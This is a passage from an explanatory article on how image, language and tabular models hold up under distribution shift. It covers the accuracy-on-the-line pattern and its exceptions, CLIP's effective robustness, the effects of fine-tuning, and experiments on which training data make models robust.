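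This argument assumes that the push is unrelated to the classifier. The assumption fails when the classifier relies on a spurious cue that the shift alters. It also fails when someone chooses the test images based on a model's mistakes. Taori and colleagues included one such set, consisting of photographs that ResNet-50, a popular network, had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply, so the results formed a bent line.

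The theory also predicts that the linear relationship will fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. The linear fit had an R² of only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the pictures. *Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* derives a weaker regularity for a broader class of models. As the amount of training data or another training setting changes, performance on shifted data either consistently rises or consistently falls as performance on familiar data improves, but the curve may not be straight and differs between types of model.

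### Where the line breaks

Accuracy on familiar data also predicts accuracy poorly under several artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, including noise. A more practical exception is Camelyon17, the test of tumour detection across hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on new ones. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and varying the training images more heavily only reduced it.

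Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that some of this apparent disorder is a trade-off between familiar and shifted accuracy. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used in training, and retrained each network's last layer many times, for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained some versions with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. For a typical network, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy on familiar slides up to a point and then fell. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for the full ten passes, this pattern disappeared, and models with almost the same familiar accuracy varied widely in shifted accuracy.

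Teney and colleagues argue that earlier surveys missed such trade-offs because they compared fully trained models of many designs, which tend to behave alike. They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, including one in which models classify scientific abstracts from a different period by subject. But they were looking for exceptions, and they say it is hard to estimate how common these are.

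Errors in the training labels can also reverse the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with a planted link between region and label. With correct labels, networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data. When the researchers corrupted labels at a rate of 50 percent, this relationship turned negative among networks that fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. It stayed positive but weakened among networks that did not fit the training data perfectly. A similar experiment with coloured digits gave a positive relationship at an error rate of 15 percent and a negative one at 20 percent.

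Memorisation again explains this. A network can fit a mislabelled example only by using its incidental details, because the real signal points to a different answer. Relying on those details does little harm on familiar data, but a shift that changes many of them together can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Sanyal and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers, provided that the shift tends to oppose the weights the classifier gives to irrelevant features. In their simulations, adding training data with a fixed rate of wrong labels raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. More data clearly makes a model less robust in this case, but the effect depends on fitting the wrong labels exactly.

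### Whether the tests contain harmful cues

The exceptions raise doubts about what the line means where it does appear. If models often rely on spurious cues, some should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data, which would break the line. Many researchers have taken the line's persistence as evidence that such cues are rare in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes it to the test sets. The paper derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious cue, and shows that the line disappears when they hold. A test set that shows the line therefore doesn't meet these conditions. The cues that help on familiar data may remain useful in the test, or change too little to hurt. Most of the leading test sets audited in the paper show the line.

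Researcher Sanmi Koyejo gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. If the test images come from another hospital that also X-rays its patients after treatment, the tube remains a good clue, and the model that is most accurate on familiar data will probably do best there too. It could still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

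The researchers recommend that developers prioritize test sets without the line. However, label errors, random variation between training runs or a change in the pattern of noise can also break the line, so its absence does not prove that a test set is good. A test set that shows the line may or may not be flawed, depending on its purpose. A hospital can use a representative sample of its own patients to learn how well a model will do on them on average, even if the useful cues are spurious. The same sample would be a poor guide to the model's performance if the hospital later changed its procedures.

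Averages can also hide harmful cues within a single test set. Suppose one model scores 72 percent on three quarters of the shifted images and 60 percent on the rest, for an average of 69 percent. A second model, which is more accurate on familiar data, scores 70 percent and 80 percent on the same two groups, for an average of 72.5 percent. Average accuracy on the shifted images rises with accuracy on familiar data, even though the second model does worse on most of the shifted images.

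Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and used an algorithm to find the examples on which shifted accuracy fell most consistently as familiar accuracy rose. The most striking result was on chest X-rays from a new hospital system, where the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000. In a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, nearly half of the examples formed a group with a negative correlation, compared with only about 6 percent in a set of object sketches.

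Searching for a negative correlation may turn one up by chance, so the researchers chose the examples with one set of models and checked them with another. Random groups of the same size kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the finding. The groups also had some medical meaning, since X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. That range matches the sizes of the largest groups with a correlation of about −0.3 or below, but a correlation of −0.3 is weak enough that the best model need not be the worst on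 such a group.

### What the line shows about scale

Where the line holds, there is good evidence that scale improves accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues deliberately varied model size and the quantity of training data, so their result does not rest only on comparing published models that differ in many ways at once. Models that gained accuracy on familiar data gained a predictable amount on shifted data, but they gained no effective robustness. In the invented example, scaling a model from 80 to 95 percent accuracy would close most of the gap, but the model would still do no better on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data predicts.

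These experiments varied the quantity of data but not its breadth, because every smaller training set was a random sample of the same collection. Teney and colleagues argue that scaling up in this way is unlikely to prevent inverse correlations, for the same reason it did not help in the example with two features. In tests by Taori and colleagues, training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only technique that gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on at least one of these tests. Two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images had 1.1 and −0.23 points, so a very large dataset was not enough. The two networks differed in design and training method, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

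The line is also a poor guide to the accuracy of models far better than those used to fit it. Recht and colleagues' equation in plain percentages implies that a model with a perfect score on the original ImageNet test would score 91 percent on ImageNetV2, while a straight line on the probit scale implies 100 percent. Both fit the 2019 models reasonably well because none of those models scored above 83 percent, but only the probit line implies that further progress on familiar data would eventually close the gap.

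For models with very broad pretraining, it is also unclear which data count as familiar. Miller and colleagues use the term only for data from the particular task, and acknowledge that additional training data make the line between familiar and shifted data less clear. The same problem affects language models, whose prediction errors on different bodies of text also follow regular trends. In the Gaussian theory, a pretrained model can rise above the line if its pretraining data contain information about the shift. Its position on the plot would be the same whether it had learned something that applies to any new conditions or had already seen pictures like those in the test.

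## How much more robust large pretrained models are

Until 2021, nearly all the image models in these comparisons had learned from ImageNet's training images, at least during final fine-tuning. OpenAI's CLIP learned from captioned images on the web instead, so researchers could test it on ImageNet and its shifted versions without giving it any ImageNet examples. It was far more accurate on the shifted versions than earlier models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

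### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP has two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other converts a piece of text into a list of the same length. The original version learned from 400 million images and their captions. For each image, as OpenAI's *CLIP* explains, the model has to pick out the text that came with it from 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text. It compares the two lists of numbers to get a similarity score, s, for each text, and turns the scores into probabilities:

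probability of a text = exp(s for that text) / sum of exp(s) over all the texts

Training raises the probability of the correct text, so images and texts that belong together end up with similar numbers.

A user can sort photographs of dogs and cats by giving the model the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choosing the one that scores higher for each photograph. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets none of the task's own training examples. The model has already seen pictures of dogs and cats in pretraining, though, since the web is full of captioned pictures of both.

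### CLIP and an ImageNet model of equal accuracy

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compared its best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, so the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on any shifted test set predicts the same shifted accuracy for both.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
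|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 (rebuilt test set) | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP's lead was smallest on ImageNetV2, the closest copy of ImageNet, and much larger on drawings and art. Across these five sets and two made from video frames, ResNet-101 made about five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75 percent. A reduction of that size would shrink a 40-point loss to 10 points.

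The table exaggerates the difference somewhat. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that network, so ResNet-101's score of 2.7 percent partly reflects how the pictures were chosen. Without that set, CLIP's average lead is still 33 points. Some sets also cover only some of ImageNet's categories, which helps explain why CLIP did better on renditions than on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues accounted for this in the 75 percent figure by using ImageNet accuracy on the matching categories.

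CLIP can also adapt to a new list of categories more easily than an ImageNet model. One of the video sets has a category for people, but ImageNet has only narrower ones, such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. An ImageNet model has to recognise people through these, whereas CLIP can use the word "person". Writing captions to suit each test set raised CLIP's accuracy on that video set by 26.9 points and its average effective robustness by about 5 points, though it made no difference on four of the seven sets. This flexibility is useful, but it doesn't show that CLIP copes better with unfamiliar pictures.

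Radford and colleagues did not claim to know why CLIP was more robust. CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in the size and variety of its training data, in learning from language, and in not being trained on ImageNet. Any of these differences could have helped.

### Early results for language models

Language models had given a similar result a year earlier. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen models on seven datasets, training them on text from one source and testing them on text from another. The models included older designs such as LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time, and pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

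In one test, models trained on pairs of image captions rated how similar two sentences were in meaning. The score is the correlation with the correct ratings, multiplied by 100. An LSTM scored 75.7 on image captions and 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa, a transformer with more pretraining data than its predecessor BERT, scored 94.2 and 94.3. RoBERTa's score fell under a larger shift, from 91.3 on news headlines to 75.5 on another set of news sentences.

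Hendrycks and colleagues reported drops in accuracy, which favour the more accurate models, so comparing odds is fairer. The models in the table below learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using either short reviews by experts or long reviews by the public. The last column shows the factor by which the shift reduced each model's odds of a right answer.

| Training reviews | Test reviews | Model | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Odds divided by |
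|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Public | LSTM | 87.5% | 78.0% | 2.0 |
| Expert | Public | RoBERTa | 95.6% | 92.8% | 1.7 |
| Public | Expert | LSTM | 89.9% | 63.7% | 5.1 |
| Public | Expert | RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | 1.6 |

When trained on expert reviews, the LSTM lost 9.5 points under the shift and RoBERTa lost only 2.8, but their odds of being correct fell by similar factors. Most of RoBERTa's advantage in that case came from its higher accuracy before the shift. When trained on public reviews, RoBERTa was clearly more robust.

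Larger versions of BERT and of a related model were no more robust to distribution shift than the smaller ones. RoBERTa did better than the large version of BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues credit its larger and more diverse pretraining data. But the quantity of text cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the less robust older models used GloVe, numerical word representations derived from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT learned from about 3 billion.

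### What fine-tuning does to robustness

OpenAI compares an ordinary ImageNet model to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past exams. If the comparison is right, training CLIP on ImageNet should raise its ImageNet accuracy but do little for its accuracy on other datasets. Radford and colleagues tested this by training a new final layer on ImageNet while leaving the rest of CLIP's image network unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on drawings. Average accuracy across the seven shifted datasets fell by about one point.

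Effective robustness declined gradually as the number of training examples grew. With 16 examples per category, the new layer roughly matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate on shifted data. With all the examples, most of CLIP's advantage over the best earlier models was gone.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found much the same for language in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. The familiar data were SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the shifted data were 15 other sets, including questions about product reviews, news and medical papers. Most fine-tuned models followed a single trend whatever their design. The researchers compared models by size in two families and found that larger ones had no clear advantage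 in effective robustness. Two methods meant to improve robustness made no noticeable difference, nor did fine-tuning only a small share of the parameters.

Models did better than this trend predicted when they answered without fine-tuning, either zero-shot or with a few solved examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning some GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 lowered their effective robustness. The best fine-tuned model still beat the best model prompted with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD and did about as well on the other sets.

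Models differ in how much robustness they keep after fine-tuning. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), fine-tuning raised a large OpenAI version of CLIP from 75 to 85 percent accuracy on ImageNet but lowered its average across five shifted sets from 72 to 67 percent. A smaller version, pretrained on two billion captioned images from LAION, scored 81 percent on ImageNet and 58 percent on the shifted sets after fine-tuning. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet's labels scored 80 and 41 percent, so the CLIP model kept a large advantage on the shifted sets. A CLIP model pretrained on only 15 million images kept almost no advantage, scoring 33 percent on the shifted sets against 31 percent for its ImageNet counterpart. That model also had a different design, so the amount of pretraining data may not be the only reason.

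Fine-tuning can reduce robustness even when most of the network stays fixed, as in the experiment by Radford and colleagues. The new final layer gives weight to every feature that helps on ImageNet, including any background or photographic style that predicts the label only in that dataset. The best predictor in the earlier two-feature example relied on the spurious cue for the same reason.

Fine-tuning the whole network can also distort what it learned in pretraining, an explanation Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2022. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂. A pretrained network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights already at their ideal value of 1. A new final layer multiplies the result by v, which starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0.

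If training adjusts only v, then v reaches 1 and the model is right everywhere. If training adjusts v, w₁ and w₂ in small steps, v and w₁ rise together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and w₁ = 1.27. The weight w₂ stays at 1 because x₂ never affects the error. The model fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but on data where x₂ varies, it gives x₂ only 79 percent of the weight it should have.

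Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in 2022, called WiSE-FT, which averages each weight's values before and after fine-tuning:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × pretrained weight + α × fine-tuned weight

The developer chooses α between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly, the network's outputs change roughly in proportion, so the averaged network's outputs are close to an average of the two networks' outputs. Suppose that, for a drawing, the pretrained network scores the right answer 3 points above its nearest rival, while the fine-tuned network scores it 1 point below. Halfway between them, the right answer leads by 1 point. For a typical ImageNet photograph, the fine-tuned network may be right by 3 points and the pretrained one wrong by 1, and the average is again correct. This works only if each network tends to be more confident when it is right than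 when it is wrong.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with weight averaging on CLIP models that they had pretrained on 15 million LAION images. Relative to the usual ImageNet line, effective robustness averaged −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 points after weight averaging.

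### Which data are familiar to CLIP

These figures for effective robustness all treat ImageNet as the familiar data, but CLIP was trained on images from the web. Suppose a model trained on ImageNet scores 80 percent on ImageNet and 50 percent on web images, while a model trained on web images scores 50 percent on ImageNet and 80 percent on web images. Both score 50 percent on drawings. If ImageNet counts as familiar, the web model appears perfectly robust on drawings, while the ImageNet model loses 30 points. If web images count as familiar, these results reverse, even though the two models are equally accurate on drawings.

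Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They trained CLIP models on YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and compared them on ImageNetV2 with models trained on ImageNet. The YFCC models generally did better when the models were matched on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did better when they were matched on accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

The researchers therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both kinds of familiar accuracy at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

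logit(shifted) = a × logit(ImageNet) + b × logit(web) + c

The constants a, b and c come from fitting the equation to more than 100 models, some of them trained on mixtures of ImageNet and web data. CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness relative to the ImageNet line but 0.00 relative to the plane. On renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22 percent of the variation across models in shifted accuracy, while the two accuracies together explained 98 percent.

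These CLIP models were used to fit the plane, so it is unsurprising that they lie close to it. Shi and colleagues also tested CLIP models that were not used in the fit, which other researchers had trained on LAION. Their average advantage shrank from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.49 points remained on renditions. Weight averaging also kept an advantage of 4.68 points, compared with 2.01 for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from this because it is unclear what counts as an averaged network's training data.

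Even if the objection is right, CLIP is still a better choice than ResNet-101 for classifying drawings. But it would do well on them because it is competent on a broader range of images, and it would be no better than other models at extending its competence to unfamiliar kinds of images. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted test sets may not have differed much from CLIP's training data. Their method also requires each model's training data, so they could not apply it directly to models whose data are private.

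The zero-shot language models that did well in the question-answering study raise the same problem. They were not trained on SQuAD, so their SQuAD scores do not measure performance on familiar data in the way a fine-tuned model's scores do.

### Stronger and less familiar shifts

A benchmark usually tests one fixed amount of each shift, which can hide how suddenly performance drops. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits at ten levels of strength. They trained networks on clean digits and on the weakest noise, then picked the ones that did best at level 4. Small networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 78 percent accuracy at level 4, 48 percent at level 5 and 27 percent at level 6. ResNet-50, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters, averaged 97, 84 and 55 percent. The larger network tolerated more noise,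 but its accuracy still fell steeply. Choosing networks by their results at level 4 slightly inflates accuracy at that level, but hardly by enough to explain drops this large.

Li and colleagues saw similar brittleness in CLIP. It adapted well to many new tasks and was sometimes almost perfect on familiar data. But when a shift was rare in its pretraining data, even a mild degree of it could lower CLIP's accuracy disproportionately compared with networks trained from scratch. Further training on the shift made CLIP considerably more robust.

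OpenAI's own tests in 2021 had also shown that CLIP was weak on tasks its pretraining data barely covered. It had learned to read text in images, but its zero-shot accuracy on handwritten digits was only 88 percent, compared with 99.75 percent for people. It was only slightly better than chance at counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car.

Training on more images did not always make models more robust. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) reports zero-shot tests in which one property of the images varied at a time. The CLIP model trained on 400 million images scored 30.1 percent on standard views, 16.0 percent when the object's pose varied and 18.4 percent when its size varied. A version trained on two billion images scored 31.9, 15.9 and 18.2 percent. The larger training set did remove a small loss of accuracy caused by coloured lighting.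 These scores are several years old and are no guide to current image models.

A pretrained network's earlier layers may hold useful information that its last layers lose. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) studied an image transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. They fitted simple classifiers to the signals at different depths, using labelled examples from each new dataset. The last layers were less useful when the new images were less like the pretraining data, and middle layers often worked better. After fine-tuning on the new dataset, the last layers worked best again.

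Even the best layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The highest accuracy from any layer was 92 percent on CIFAR-10 pictures and 63 percent on CIFAR-10 pictures with speckle noise. Each classifier learned from labelled examples of the new data, so the experiment measures what the network's features contain. A model without such examples could do worse.

### Pretrained models for tables

Some pretrained models also work on tables of records, such as loan files and survey answers. A tabular foundation model takes in a set of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on predicting whether borrowers would repay a home loan, whether children had high levels of lead in their blood, and whether Americans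 would vote. In the voting task, the labelled rows came from outside the South and the shifted test rows from the South. The two sets of rows differed in household poverty for the lead task, and in how common each outcome was for the loan task.

The researchers scored each model by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The reported scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, with the largest drops for lead. Models that did better on familiar rows also tended to do better on shifted rows, as earlier research found for ordinary tabular models, and none consistently beat that trend. Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives these models no inherent robustness.

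The paper also compares models by type of pretraining data. Those it classes as pretrained on real tables scored highest under shift, but their scores fell by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic tables. This comparison is shaky because the paper lists one model, TabFM, under real data but elsewhere describes its pretraining data as synthetic. The paper also says that every model got worse under shift, but a few of its reported results improved slightly.

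The evidence only partly supports the conclusion about robustness. Loza and colleagues did not run any non-pretrained models on the same data, so they could show that pretraining did not eliminate the losses, but could not tell whether it reduced them. They also left two of the nine models out of the voting test because of the computation required. The familiar test set for loans had only 278 rows, so chance could move a score by about 0.03, which is more than the average loss in any of the groups.

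## Experiments on where the robustness comes from

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible reasons why CLIP was more robust than earlier image models. They are the size of the training set, the source of its images, learning from captions, using captions to classify images, and the contrastive objective, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own text.

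They ruled out dataset size because Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found that models trained on smaller random samples of a dataset stay on the same line.

To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and category labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained some networks on the captions, as CLIP does, and others on the labels of the same images. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the caption-trained networks OpenAI's pretrained text network raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

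These models were weak enough that a small benefit from language could have gone unnoticed. The best one trained on the original captions scored 31.5 percent on ImageNet and 2.7 percent on drawings. The researchers therefore also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC, the collection of 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11 percent of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on shifted sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 percent for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's.

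The other possible sources of robustness made little difference. More than a hundred experiments varied the wording of captions at test time, and effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would if random guesses replaced some of the model's answers. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive objectives showed little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation was the source of the images. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of CLIP's training data, but they compared whole collections, which differ in subject matter, style and method of selection. Their experiments show that the choice of images affects robustness, but not which property of the images is responsible.

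### Mixing data sources

If different images help with different shifts, combining several sources might give a model the strengths of each. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images from sites such as Flickr, Wikipedia and Reddit. No collection was best for every shift. Pictures from Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, gave the best results on drawings, while Reddit pictures gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. All six collections produced the same line on ImageNetV2.

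The researchers then mixed 7.5 million YFCC images with 7.5 million from LAION. Models trained on this mixture fell on a line between those for the two sources. Models trained on all 30 million images fell on much the same line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Adding a second source diluted the robustness gained from the better one.

A simple theory explains why doubling the data didn't help. Nguyen and colleagues consider a linear classifier and two test sets, and derive the slope of the line that relates the two accuracies on the probit scale:

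slope = (s₂ × c₂) / (s₁ × c₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how closely the training data resemble the familiar and shifted test sets, and c₁ and c₂ measure how clearly the classes stand out from noise in each set. The number of training examples does not appear, because it changes both probit scores by the same factor. Suppose a model has probit scores of 0.5 on familiar data and 0.25 on shifted data, which correspond to accuracies of 69 and 60 percent. Doubling the training data multiplies both scores by √2, which raises the accuracies to 76 and 64 percent but leaves the slope at one half. Mixing two training sources averages the directions in which they separate the classes, so the mixture's slope falls between the slopes of the two sources.

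Effective robustness doesn't count the accuracy a model gains from more data, so a mixture can still be the better choice overall. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that any additional variety makes a model more robust. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and using more of the good ones. Their datasets were far smaller than the 400 million images used to train OpenAI's CLIP, though the researchers cite evidence that models trained on 15 million images or fewer follow the same trend as the full-sized ones.

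### Near matches and whole styles

Training on a large web collection may make a model more robust simply because the collection contains pictures like those in the tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near copies of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet Sketch pictures in LAION's 400 million images, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35 percent of the sketches that had no close counterpart in its training data, and up to 69 percent of those with duplicates.

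To find out how much these matches mattered, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again. They started with their deduplicated version of LAION, which had about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet training image was. Afterwards, the test sketches were as far from the LAION data as from ImageNet.

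Removing the training images closest to the test sketches took out 8.3 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. An ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14 percent on the sketches. Removing the images closest to any of the six test sets lowered CLIP's accuracy to 44.1 percent on the sketches and from 72.9 to 67.9 percent on the art and other renditions in ImageNet-R. Near matches therefore accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

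A year later, members of the same group reached what looks like the opposite conclusion (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They removed a whole family of styles instead of the closest matches. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images, mostly photographs, keep fine texture, while renditions such as drawings and paintings simplify it. They used these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection, with thresholds set so that about 98 percent of the accepted images were classified correctly. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds.

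| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. The dataset size and training method stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference. Adding more natural images did not close the gap. Across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images remained about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition sets as models trained on random LAION images.

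Both results can be true because the experiments removed different images. For a test sketch of a dog, the 2023 procedure removed the most similar training images, which would mainly be other sketches of dogs, but kept sketches of cats and furniture. A model could learn from those how drawings represent objects, learn from photographs what dogs look like, and combine the two. The 2024 procedure removed drawings regardless of their subject. The researchers ran their new classifiers on the 2023 dataset and found that at least 6.4 percent of it, or around 11 million images, were still renditions.

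CLIP therefore did not need close copies of the test pictures, but most of its success on renditions depended on having trained on renditions of some kind. Models trained only on natural images were as robust on ObjectNet and other photographic test sets as models trained on all of LAION, so the 2024 paper overstates its case for natural images when it calls the apparent robustness of web-trained models an illusion. The researchers did not remove unusual viewpoints or settings from the natural images, so it is unclear how much of this robustness also comes from coverage, the extent to which training data already contain cases like those in the test.

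### New combinations of object and style

The 2023 researchers had asked whether CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, built training sets to test this. They began with a collection of mostly natural images that covered every category, and added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches or quickdraw images, which are very rough doodles. The models then classified pictures in one of these styles, choosing from the full list of categories, though the test pictures all came from one part of the list.

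| Training data in addition to natural images | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches from the other part of the list | 19.2% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches from the other part of the list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of things not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the test categories | 44.3% |

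Training on other styles helped a good deal even when the model had never seen a sketch, which is evidence that broad training can prepare a model for an unfamiliar style. But some styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered accuracy.

Sketches from the other part of the list made the models slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the categories they had seen as sketches, which is wrong for every test picture. When the researchers instead used sketches of things that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9 percent, closing about 70 percent of the gap between the model trained on natural images alone and the one that had seen sketches of the test categories. Those sketches came from a different collection, so the change of categories may not fully explain the gain.

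These results support the explanation of the 2023 experiment, but a model that has seen an object and a style separately does not always recognize the object in that style. With quickdraw doodles, a model trained on all the styles scored 50.7 percent on categories it had seen as doodles and 1.7 percent on the others. Removing the names of styles from the captions did not help. Inside the network, doodles had fewer important units in common with other pictures of the same objects. The model seems to have learned to process doodles separately, so what it had learned about an object from other styles helped little.

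Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures. The classifiers benefited from a wider range of styles too, but CLIP consistently did better. Language may therefore contribute to robustness, though less than the choice of images.

### How often a concept appears

Coverage is also a matter of degree, because a concept can be present in the training data but rare. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found that a model's zero-shot performance on a concept grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining examples of it, so steady gains required exponentially more examples.

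If every tenfold increase in examples added 10 points of accuracy, a model trained on 100 examples of a concept would need 900 more to gain 10 points and another 9,000 to gain the next 10. Enlarging the whole collection tenfold would add only 10 points for a rare concept, and most of the new images would show things that were already common. Searching specifically for examples of the rare concept would usually be more efficient.

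Related material can reduce the number of examples a model needs. In the 2024 study of styles, which added renditions to sets of natural images, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The models evidently learned something useful about renditions from natural images, but adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy more than adding a much larger number of natural images.

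### Failures that pretraining can and cannot prevent

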